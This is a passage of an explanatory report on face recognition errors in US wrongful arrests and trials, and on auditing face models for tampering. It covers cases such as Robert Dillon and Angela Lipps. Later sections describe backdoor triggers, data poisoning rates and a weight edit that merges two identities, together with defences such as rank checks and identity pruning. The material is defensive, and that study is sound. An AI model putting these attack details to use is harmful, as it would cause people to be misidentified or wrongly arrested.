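The regulator took a long time to learn about even a much larger flaw. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complains that nobody had told it about the bias in the national police database's software, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. That bias affected whole groups of people, and it became visible when testers reported the results separately by sex, age and ethnic group. The same breakdown would not reveal an attack that merges two people's identities, because two people are too few to change the rate for any group.

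## Consequences for arrests and court evidence

American police have repeatedly searched for a culprit's face with recognition software and then arrested an innocent person from its list of candidates. Nobody has reported tampering in any of these cases, but someone misidentified by a tampered system would face the same sequence of events and find the mistake even harder to prove.

### From a candidate list to an arrest

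On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nine months later, deputies arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes how he came to be arrested, though it contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

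The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for the smaller Jacksonville Beach police department, using a grainy surveillance image. The lawsuit, quoted by CBS News, describes the face in the image as "partially shadowed and off-axis". Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that an investigator at the sheriff's office told the Jacksonville Beach officer that the image was a "93% match" for Dillon.

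That number is a similarity score on the product's own scale, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. Florida's statewide gallery, which the sheriff's office can search, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a search of that gallery would return about 38 wrong images above the threshold. If the search also returned the culprit's picture, an officer who picked one of the results at random would be right about one time in 40. If it did not, any pick would be wrong, however high its score.

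On 15 December the officer telephoned Dillon, who denied any involvement, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. A restaurant employee had said that the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away. A search of licence plate cameras did not find Dillon's vehicles in the area in the days around the incident. The officer still put Dillon's photo in a line-up and showed it to an employee who had not seen the incident, and the employee picked Dillon. The officer never showed the girl any photographs.

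The officer applied for an arrest warrant on 31 July 2024. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* says the officer did not tell the court about the regular customer, Dillon's denial or the licence plate search. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but it took him nearly a year to clear his record, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

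All the agencies involved already treated face recognition only as a source of leads. The Jacksonville sheriff told local reporters that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest, he would probably kick them out of his office. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the statewide system, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that any liability lies with the arresting officer. The Jacksonville Beach police had a written rule to the same effect, but according to the ACLU, it did not specify how to judge a probe image, what other evidence an officer needed or what to tell the judge.

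### How well people check the software's suggestions

Between the search and the arrest, somebody has to decide whether any of the candidates is the person in the probe image. Most people overestimate how well they can do this. Comparing two pictures of a stranger is much harder than recognising a friend, which we can do even in terrible photographs.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people check face recognition results in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They gave people a photo of an adult and a list of the eight most similar faces that software had found in a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the lists, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than either group. They still made errors on roughly 30% of the lists, the figure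 that Dillon's lawyers cite for professional examiners.

Examiners do much better with more time and an easier task. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues asked several groups to compare 20 difficult pairs of photos, and gave the examiners three months. They measured accuracy as the chance that someone would rate a random pair showing one person as more similar than a random pair showing two, so guessing would score 0.50.

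| Who compared the faces | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| People with unusual natural ability ("super-recognisers") | 0.83 |
| Trained facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |

When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's, the median score rose to 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Combining the ratings could correct errors because people and software made different mistakes.

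The experiment is good evidence for combining examiners with algorithms, but police usually do it in a way that loses much of the benefit. The examiners in the experiment rated the pairs without knowing the algorithm's answer, whereas a detective sees only the faces that the software has already selected, often with a score attached. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of such a suggestion. They asked nearly 400 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with or without the label, but it shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. This made a borderline pair labelled "same" more likely to be accepted as a match.

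A police force could keep an examiner's judgment more independent by mixing the candidates with other faces and removing scores and names before the examiner compares them with the probe. The task would still be harder than most laboratory tests, because the candidates are lookalikes from a gallery of millions.

### Why a line-up repeats the mistake

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among those of people they know to be innocent, called fillers. The line-up can be a useful test if the suspicion came from something other than appearance, such as a fingerprint, but it is a poor one if the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit. The fillers resemble the suspect, not necessarily the culprit, so an innocent lookalike will often be the face on the page that looks most like the culprit. The ACLU describes the witness's choice as a repeat of the software's error.

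A calculation shows how much this matters. The odds that a suspect is guilty change with each new piece of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| New evidence | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
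|---|---|---|---|
| A witness picks someone police suspected because of a tip, from six photos | 60% | 17% | 29% |
| A witness picks a lookalike whom the software found | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| Someone used the suspect's bank card 1,000 miles away at the time | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |

The line-up with the lookalike raises the probability only from 10% to 12%, but it would look as convincing in a police report as the line-up in the first row. The bank record almost rules the suspect out because it does not depend on the suspect's face.

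Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares face searches to medical screening, where a test for an infection may be designed to allow many false positives because medical professionals then examine the patients. The comparison is useful, but it works only if the second test measures something new, and a line-up after a face search measures resemblance again.

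### Evidence that police had or could have had

The best-known American case began in 2018, when someone stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a face recognition search for the thief. According to records from a later lawsuit, an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams was ninth on the list of candidates. A detective showed a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the surveillance video but had not seen the theft itself. The contractor picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Nobody had asked where he was at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car.

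In April and May 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from bank accounts in North Dakota, and police in Fargo used face recognition to identify her as Angela Lipps, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Lipps lived in Tennessee and said she had never been on an aeroplane. WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four children.

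Accounts of her jail time range from under four months to "nearly six months", partly because some count only the time in Tennessee. Tampa Free Press' *Face of a Stranger* says she spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee without bail, which fits her transfer to North Dakota at the end of October. The Mary Sue's *A Tennessee grandmother spent 5 months in jail* dates her release to Christmas Eve. If both are right, she spent 163 days in custody, or a little over five months.

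Her bank statement ended the case. Gall (2026) reports that her lawyer found purchases in Tennessee at the times when she was supposedly committing fraud in North Dakota. The police then interviewed her for the first time and released her a few days later. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that by March the police had admitted that the investigation went wrong. In September, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported that she was suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million.

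A less familiar case shows how police can receive a match without learning where it came from. After someone impersonated account holders at banks in three Maryland counties, a bank investigator sent a picture of the culprit to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) recounts that the investigator told police in the first county only that software had identified her, and that police in the other two learned she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail after what looked like three separate investigations, all of which relied on the same anonymous search.

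In all of these cases, ordinary evidence pointed away from the suspect:

| Person | Evidence pointing away from them | What the police did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Licence plate search, distance from home | Left it out of the warrant application |
| Robert Williams | A video from his car | Did not ask for an alibi |
| Angela Lipps | Purchases in Tennessee | Saw it after five months, from her lawyer |
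| Kimberlee Williams | Social media posts from Oklahoma | Did not look |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprints from the scene | Arrested him before the results came back |
| Trevis Williams, New York | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the culprit | Arrested him anyway |

The error is easiest to stop before the line-up. Checking whether a candidate was in the state where the crime took place requires only a few phone calls or records requests. Once a witness has picked a face, both the witness and the detective have a reason to defend the choice.

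### How many people this has happened to

The ACLU keeps the most widely cited count of people wrongfully arrested in the United States after police relied on an incorrect face recognition result. As of June 2026, it included 15 known people. Police had used a photo line-up in more than half of these cases. Yu and Wessler note that most of the people arrested were Black.

The count is already too low because it does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky jailed for another man's cheque fraud. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described another wrongful arrest in the Jacksonville area.

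Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her story became public only in April 2026. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin two months after her, and his story became public in January 2025. People can be added to the list only if they learn that police used face recognition, which police reports do not always mention. Nobody knows how many searches American police run, either, so the count is little help in estimating how often a search leads to such an arrest. It is strong evidence only that the written rule "investigative lead only" does not reliably prevent these arrests.

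### What judges have said about arrests

To arrest someone in the United States, police need probable cause, which is more than a suspicion but much less than proof. A judge who issues a warrant normally hears only from the police. If an officer deliberately or recklessly leaves out an important fact, a later court can add it back and decide whether the application would still have shown probable cause. *Plausible Cause*, an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics. On this view, police must explain why the facts point to a particular person so that a judge can examine their reasoning, and a similarity score alone does not provide that explanation.

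Osorio's lawsuit has produced the clearest ruling so far. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who allegedly identified him with face recognition alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

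Meredith also denied the detective qualified immunity for now. This doctrine protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. The ruling is therefore important, but it came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and other courts do not have to follow the decision.

It also matters what counts as corroboration. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run a face recognition search on an image from a petrol station video, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because she had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The judge found that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would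 have ruled her out. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

The two rulings are compatible. An officer who arrests someone on a match alone may have to pay damages, but one who also holds a line-up may not, even though a line-up after a face search provides little new information. It is therefore unclear whether the Kentucky principle would have helped most of the people on the ACLU's list.

In 2024, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed to new rules that bar its police from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead followed by a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in warrants. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using the technology.

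### From a lead to evidence at trial

A lead does not have to meet any standard of reliability. Police may follow a poor face match or an anonymous phone call, provided that what they find is good evidence in its own right. At trial, prosecutors usually do not mention the face recognition search. They present the witness who picked the defendant from the line-up, or an officer who compares the pictures, and the jury may never learn that the name came from face recognition software.

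If prosecutors did want to present a match as proof, it would have to pass a test for expert evidence. American courts use two main versions:

- Under the older *Frye* test, from 1923, the method must be generally accepted among specialists in the field. Some states still use it.
- Under the *Daubert* test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1993, the judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists accept it.

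Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which builds on *Daubert*, requires the side presenting an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Face recognition might qualify as a reliable method on the strength of NIST's benchmarks and still not be reliably applied in a particular case. An FMR that NIST measured on visa photos does not measure how often the software is wrong about a dark, tilted face from a ceiling camera.

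Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* says face matches are absent from trials because the technology gives probabilities, not definite answers. This cannot be the whole reason, because courts routinely admit DNA evidence, which is also probabilistic. The difference is that a DNA laboratory can usually say how rare a profile is in the population, while a police force with a similarity score generally cannot say how many other people would score as high against the same probe image.

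Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not settle what happens when a lawyer presents a program's output without an expert who can explain it and be cross-examined. A proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same reliability standards as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable, the rule could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

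Even then, Rule 707 would not have prevented any of the arrests described here. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern federal trials and do not apply when a judge issues a warrant. Most American criminal cases are in state courts, which have their own rules. Rule 707 would matter mainly if prosecutors began to present face matches to juries.

Judges sometimes exclude evidence that police found with the help of a match. In an Ohio murder case, police searched the home of a suspect, Tolbert, after running a face search with Clearview, a commercial service. According to Biometric Update, the detective's affidavit did not mention that the software had also returned other people. Judge McMonagle excluded the evidence from the home. Prosecutors appealed, and the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, and its allies argued in their *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief* that the warrant resulted from intentional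 or reckless false statements. The match itself was never going to be evidence at trial, but a flaw in how police used it put everything they found afterwards at risk of exclusion.

### What the defence gets to see

American prosecutors must disclose evidence that could help the defendant. This duty should cover a face recognition candidate list that includes other plausible faces, but courts have disagreed.

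In 2015, undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man and took a poor photograph of him. Florida's statewide face recognition system returned Willie Allen Lynch as a possible match, with low confidence. According to the ACLU, an analyst still sent the officers Lynch's photo and criminal history, identifying him as the likely seller. Lynch was convicted, and argued on appeal that he should have received the photos of the other possible matches. A Florida appeal court upheld the conviction in 2018. It reasoned that he had not shown those photos would have changed the outcome, because the jurors had compared the seller's picture with Lynch themselves.

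This makes the defendant's position difficult, because nobody can show what difference a photograph would have made without seeing it. The studies of unfamiliar faces also give little reason to trust a jury's own comparison, especially when the software picked the defendant for resembling the person in the picture.

A New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* in 2023. A search had linked the defendant to a robbery, and the defendant asked for information about the software, its error rates, the original and edited versions of the probe, and the analyst who chose the candidate. The court ordered prosecutors to provide it, reasoning that the defense needed these details to challenge the identification because the technology was new and untested in the state's courts.

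An analyst may edit a probe image before the search by brightening the face, turning it to the front or filling in missing parts. Editing software can add details that were not in the original. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington State excluded a video that the defence had enhanced with AI, because specialists in forensic video did not accept the method.

A right to disclosure is little help if the defence does not know that a face recognition search took place. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how police can write that they identified a suspect "upon review of surveillance footage and subsequent investigation" and leave out the software. The file the defence receives may contain only the evidence that police collected after the search. Defence lawyers therefore have to ask directly whether anyone, including a bank or another police force, used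 face recognition at any point.

### Finding out whether someone altered the system

The disclosure in *Arteaga* would help a defendant show that a probe image was poor or that an analyst chose badly, but showing that the model was tampered with requires more. Someone who edits a model's weights to make it treat two people as one changes the numbers in the model file but leaves the program code unchanged, so the source code that defence lawyers often request would look normal. An expert needs the model itself, or at least the chance to run chosen photos through it.

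To repeat the search, the expert would need several records from the day it took place:

- the original probe, every edited version, and the face crop that the software produced from it
- the exact model files for detection and feature extraction, with hashes that the police recorded at the time
- the threshold, the length of the candidate list and any filters, for example by sex or age
- the gallery as it then was, or at least the matched photo, its source and any changes to its label
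- the complete candidate list with scores, and notes on who looked at it and what they already knew

A hash of the model calculated after a dispute begins proves little, because the supplier may have updated the model by then. If the police used a rented online service, they may never have had the model and may not know which version produced their results.

If the expert can reproduce the match, two more tests help explain it. Suppose the search matched the probe to Anna, but investigators now think the probe shows Ben. The first test uses a clean model from another supplier to compare the probe with Anna's gallery photo. The second uses the police model to compare new, clear photos of Anna and Ben.

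| What went wrong | Probe and gallery photo, clean model | New photos of Anna and Ben, police model |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben look alike | High score | High score |
| The probe is too poor to distinguish people | Usually a low score | Low score |
| Someone stored Ben's photo under Anna's name | High score | Low score |
| Someone edited the model to merge them | Low score | High score |

The last row is a warning sign but not proof, because a weaker model that nobody has tampered with may also confuse two people whom a better one can tell apart. The score helps to separate these explanations, since an ordinary mistake will often score just above the threshold, while a merged pair can score as high as two photos of one person. The supplier's original release, if anyone kept a copy, would be an even better comparison. A backdoor with a trigger might pass the second test, because the new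 photos would not contain the trigger. The expert would then have to cover any unusual object or pattern in the probe and run the search again.

The tests are harder if nobody knows who Ben is. The expert can still search the gallery with new photos of Anna and check whether a stranger's pictures appear among her own. This should happen with a sound model only if the stranger resembles her.

Police and suppliers have a legitimate reason not to hand over a face recognition model freely, because an attacker with a copy can design glasses or patches that fool it far more often than an attacker without one. A court can address this risk by letting the expert test the model on the supplier's premises, under an order not to take anything away.

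### When the defendant is guilty

Any defendant can easily suggest that someone tampered with the face recognition system, and few jurors could judge the claim. A prosecutor who cannot say which model produced the match has no good answer to it.

Without specific evidence, however, the claim that someone tampered with the model is a very weak defence. Even if someone had merged one random pair of people in a gallery of ten million, the chance that a particular defendant belonged to that pair would be one in five million. A lookalike or a poor photo is a far more likely cause of a false match. The claim deserves more weight if there is evidence such as an unexplained change to the model file, a supplier with a grudge, or a clean copy of the model that does not match the two faces.

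The calculation does not apply to someone who had access to the system. A technician planning a burglary could merge their identity with a colleague's beforehand, then point out after an arrest that the software also matches their face to the colleague's. An insider in a FIBA attack, who enrols with a pattern that others can wear, has a similar excuse. Investigators should ask who could have changed the model or the gallery, and whether that person benefits from the confusion.

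In either case, the doubt affects only the match. If police found the stolen watches in the defendant's home, or the defendant's fingerprints on the till, the prosecution does not need the match. But police must have obtained that evidence lawfully, so an honest warrant application also protects a sound case against a guilty person. Where the match is the only evidence linking the defendant to the crime, the risk of an ordinary false match is already reason enough not to convict, and the possibility of tampering is a further reason.

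Missing records tend to hurt the defendant more than the police. The US Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates the defendant's constitutional rights only if the police acted in bad faith. A force that routinely deletes its candidate lists and overwrites old models will seldom be acting in bad faith. Unless state law or a supplier contract requires police to keep these records, an innocent person may be unable to show that the system was altered.

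## Cleaning the data and the model when retraining

Suppose Anna's employer downloads a face model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 photos of its 1,000 staff, so that the model works better in the light at the office doors. The downloaded model may already contain a backdoor or an edited layer, or someone may have added poisoned pictures to the staff photos.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, similarly distinguish attackers who control the whole training process from those who control only part of it. If the attacker trained the model, the user can examine only the finished model. If the attacker only poisoned some of the data, whoever runs the training can also inspect the pictures and monitor the network as it learns. Guo and colleagues note that a defence usually works well only against the kind of attacker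 it was designed for. For example, checking every staff photo doesn't protect against a backdoor in the downloaded weights, nor does starting with a sound model protect against a colleague who mislabels 25 photos.

### Where the base model came from

Fine-tuning does not make an untrusted model safe. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) lists third-party pretrained models among the ways a backdoor can reach a user, even if the user fine-tunes the model before deploying it. Few operators can avoid such models, because training a good one from scratch takes powerful hardware and millions of pictures.

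An operator should therefore find out who trained the model, on which data, starting from which earlier model, and who could have changed the file since. A digital signature shows whether the file has changed since the developer signed it. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who breaks into a download site can replace both the model and the hash published beside it, but cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

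A signature does not show that the model is clean, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned pictures would sign the backdoored model in good faith. Signatures also help less when several people have modified and shared a model. Zehavi and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again as a fine-tuned version. The original developer's signature no longer matches the file, and a signature from the attacker shows only who uploaded it.

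In that case the operator should get the signed original as well and compare the weights. If the supplier claims to have trained only the last layer, every number in the earlier layers must be identical. In the last layer, the pattern of the differences matters more than their size. Ordinary training nudges a layer in a great many directions at once. Weight Surgery, the edit that merges two people or makes one unrecognisable, removes a direction u from the layer's weights W, which gives

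W_new − W_old = −u (uᵀ W_old)

Each column of this difference is a multiple of the same arrow u, so the change lies along one direction out of 512. Stretching the space to keep a merged pair close together adds a second direction. A difference confined to one or two directions is a strong warning sign but not proof, because some legitimate fine-tuning methods also change a layer along only a few directions to save memory. Further training after an edit would blur the pattern.

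Weight Surgery changes only the last layer, so the operator can remove the edit completely by copying that layer from the signed original. This also erases any legitimate fine-tuning in the layer, but the operator can redo it on its own photos. A backdoor learned from poisoned pictures would survive, because it can be in any layer.

### The rank check for removed directions

Zehavi and colleagues describe a check for their own attack that needs only the suspect model file, so it can be used when the original is not available. It uses the rank of the last layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the layer's output can take.

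In the earlier three-dimensional example, the edit merged Anna with an impostor by replacing the first two numbers of every embedding with their average. As a matrix, this edit has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first two rows are the same, so the first two numbers of every embedding come out equal. The embeddings now lie on a plane, and the rank is 2 instead of 3.

In a real model with 512 dimensions, the last layer has 512 rows, one for each number in the embedding. Training is noisy and very unlikely to produce a row that is an exact combination of the others, so an untouched layer should have rank 512. Removing one direction lowers the rank to 511. Comparing rows may not reveal the edit, because no two need to look alike, so an auditor calculates the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in each of 512 independent directions.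 One edit makes one of these values zero, apart from rounding errors, and ten separate edits would make ten of them zero. Zehavi and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the edit barely affects the overall distribution of the other values.

The calculation takes seconds and doesn't require photos or a guess about whose identity is affected. But Zehavi and colleagues found a way to disguise an edited layer so that it passes this check. A zero is therefore a good reason to reject a model, while a full rank is weak evidence that nobody has edited it. The check also misses ordinary backdoors, because a model can learn a trigger without losing a direction.

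### Auditing the staff photos

Even a clean base model can pick up a backdoor from the operator's own pictures. In experiments by Le Roux and colleagues, the attack worked when one in 2,000 training pictures was poisoned, or 25 in a set of 50,000. If Anna has 50 genuine photos, adding 25 poisoned ones under her name brings her total to 75, which would look normal if some of her colleagues have 80 or 100.

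The attacker may be one of the staff. Unnervik and colleagues poisoned the training data of FaceNet models so that one person wearing a trigger passed as another, while the models still recognised both people correctly without the trigger. A large checkerboard trigger worked in 98.7% of cases on average. A small square trigger averaged 39% and varied widely between models, so a poisoning attempt can fail.

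Spot checks are a poor way to find 25 pictures. If someone inspects n photos chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture is about

1 − (1 − n/50,000)^25

Checking 1,000 photos gives a 40% chance, and a 95% chance requires about 5,650. But someone can check every photo in a small set. At three seconds per photo, 50,000 photos take about 42 hours, roughly one working week. Checking a public set of 5.8 million photos would take one person more than two years. Ideally, colleagues would do the checking, because people are much better at recognising faces they know.

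Software can do a first check by averaging the embeddings of all the photos labelled "Anna" and comparing each photo with the average. If two genuine photos of her typically score 0.77 against each other, each scores about 0.88 against the average of her genuine photos, while a stranger's photo scores around 0. Adding 25 photos of different strangers would hardly move the average, because their embeddings point in different directions, but 25 photos of Ben would pull it about 27 degrees towards him. His photos would then score 0.39 and hers 0.78, still a clear gap. The operator should compute these embeddings with a second model from a different supplier, since a compromised base model might place the poisoned photos exactly where the attacker wants them.

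An outlier search has to compare each picture with others under the same name. In the older classifier experiments, the filter discarded the most unusual 5% of all training pictures but caught none of the poisoned ones, probably because a photo of Ben shows an ordinary face and looks out of place only among photos of Anna.

A duplicate search compares every photo with every other, whatever their labels. It reports pairs whose similarity scores are too high for separate shots, and pairs that match although their labels differ. For 50,000 photos this means 1.25 billion comparisons, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, about 1,250 pairs of different people would match by chance, so somebody has to check the results.

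| Poison in the photos | Comparison with the same person's photos | Duplicate search across names |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers with a patch, labelled as Anna | Finds it | Finds it if the strangers also appear under their own names |
| Photos with a patch and shuffled names | Finds most of it | Finds it if the same people also appear under their own names |
| Altered copies of one photo of Ben, labelled as Anna | Finds it | Finds it, because the copies are nearly identical |
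| Genuine photos of Anna with a patch added | Usually misses it | Finds it only if the unaltered photos are also in the set |

The attack in the last row is the hardest to catch because every label is correct. It rarely worked with a small patch, so a thorough label check removes most of the danger from small triggers. For larger patterns, someone has to look for objects or marks that keep recurring in the photos.

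### Limiting the number of photos per person

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on a large dataset with many identities and a limit on the number of photos of each. If the dataset has K identities with the same number of photos each, poisoning every photo under one name poisons only 1/K of the dataset, so the limit does little unless there are many identities.

| People in the training data | Largest share one name can reach |
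|---|---|
| 85,000 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

The attack failed when the attacker's share of the training photos was 0.0001 and worked when it was 0.0005. A limit on photos per person would therefore have stopped an attacker who used a single name in the large public set. However low the limit, it cannot rule out an attack on a company with 1,000 staff. Lowering it from 50 photos to 20 reduces everyone's contribution equally, so one person could still supply 0.001 of the photos.

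A small operator can dilute the poisoned pictures by adding pictures from a trusted set. Mixing the 50,000 staff photos with 950,000 others lowers the share of 25 poisoned pictures to 0.000025. This works only if training uses all the pictures equally often, but an operator who wants the model to adapt to its own cameras may prefer to use the staff photos more often. The cut-off between success and failure is also approximate.

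An attacker can also avoid the limit by spreading the poisoned data over many names, because shuffled labels also planted a backdoor in tests by Le Roux and colleagues. Those tests poisoned 5% of the data. For the company, that would be 2,500 wrong labels, and even a brief spot check would find some of them.

### Removing the identities that the network learns fastest

According to Le Roux and colleagues, Voth and colleagues had warned that no defence existed against backdoors in open-set face recognition. Le Roux and colleagues then developed one, early identity pruning, which relies on a trigger being easier to learn than a face. A coloured patch looks the same in every picture, while a person's face changes with the light, angle and expression, so a network learning from scratch tends to classify the poisoned identity correctly before it recognises real people.

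The defence works as follows:

1. During the first 500 batches, the software counts how many pictures of each identity appear and how many of them the network assigns to the right name.
2. At batch 500, it divides the second count by the first and removes the identity with the highest accuracy from the training data.
3. It resets the counts, trains for another 500 batches and removes the next identity.
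4. After ten removals, at batch 5,000, it stops, and training continues normally.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on five open-set extractors. In all five, the attack success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, so the software must have removed the poisoned identity in one of its first six removals. The network then stopped responding to the trigger, because no picture reinforced that response any more. The finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones.

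The method also removed nine innocent identities, about one in 9,000 of those in the training data. These people lose very little, because an open-set system can enrol someone whose photos it never trained on. An operator trying the method would do better to follow the description in the text than the printed pseudo-code, which selects the identity with the lowest accuracy. That must be a mistake, because it would remove the people who are hardest to learn and keep the poison.

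These results are encouraging, but Le Roux and colleagues tested only training from scratch, and Anna's employer is fine-tuning a finished model. A pretrained model already places each employee's photos close together, so it may learn the honest identities at once and the trigger later, in which case the identity it learns fastest would be an honest one.

The timetable doesn't suit a small dataset either. With 5.8 million pictures and 1,024 per batch, all ten removals happen before the network has seen every picture once. With 50,000 pictures, a full pass takes only 49 batches, so the first removal would come after ten passes and the last after about a hundred. The model would have learned the trigger long before then. An operator could remove identities sooner, but nobody has shown how soon is best. The method also assumes that the poisoned pictures share one name, or at most a few, so it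 would probably miss an attack that shuffles labels.

### Whether clean photos can wash out a backdoor

If the downloaded model has a backdoor, fine-tuning it on clean staff photos might remove the backdoor, but there is no strong reason to expect this. Training changes a network to correct its errors on the pictures it sees. Clean photos don't contain the trigger patch, so the network's reaction to the patch causes no errors for training to correct. The backdoor fades only if the weights that carry it happen to change for other reasons.

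In experiments, whether fine-tuning on clean pictures removes a backdoor has depended on chance and the training settings. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested this on backdoored image classifiers in two set-ups, counting a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 models in one set-up but from only one of eight in the other, where the trigger still worked 37% of the time on average. Both set-ups used the same simple type of attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and lorries. They differed in the network, the share of poisoned data and other training settings, so an operator cannot tell in advance which result to expect.

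How much of the network the operator retrains also affects whether the trigger keeps working. Many operators freeze the early layers and train only the last one, because this is quick and needs few photos. The frozen layers still turn the trigger into the same strong signal, and nothing in the retraining teaches the last layer to ignore it. Retraining every layer may weaken the signal, but it can also damage what the model has learned about faces in general, especially with photos of only 1,000 people.

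After Weight Surgery, by contrast, the early layers still separate Anna's photos from the impostor's, so training a new last layer from random starting values would remove the edit. Continuing to train the edited layer is less certain to help, particularly if the data doesn't include the impostor's photos. Nobody seems to have tested either option on an edited model.

Almost all the repair experiments here used classifiers with a fixed set of outputs. Their results apply most directly to the liveness model, which has two outputs, "live" and "spoof", so Le Roux and colleagues advise operators to protect liveness models with existing defences for classifiers. The same results show what might work for the open-set extractor.

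### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

Pruning is meant to remove the neurons, or small units of the network, that carry the backdoor. Some neurons respond strongly to the trigger but rarely to ordinary pictures. The operator runs clean pictures through the model, records how active each neuron is, and deletes the least active ones. Fine-tuning then restores the accuracy lost through pruning.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that pruning a single layer, without fine-tuning, cut the success rate of a backdoor in a face recognition network from 99% to 0%. Pruning was less effective on speech, where the rate fell from 77% to 13%, and on traffic signs, where it fell from 98% to 35%. The face network was an early design that chose from a fixed list of names.

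Pruning has proved unreliable against later attacks. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares several repairs on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate before and after three of them. ANP deletes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, and RNP first makes the network unlearn and then recover its normal task, to expose the backdoor neurons.

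| Trigger | Before | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 100% | 3% | 7% |
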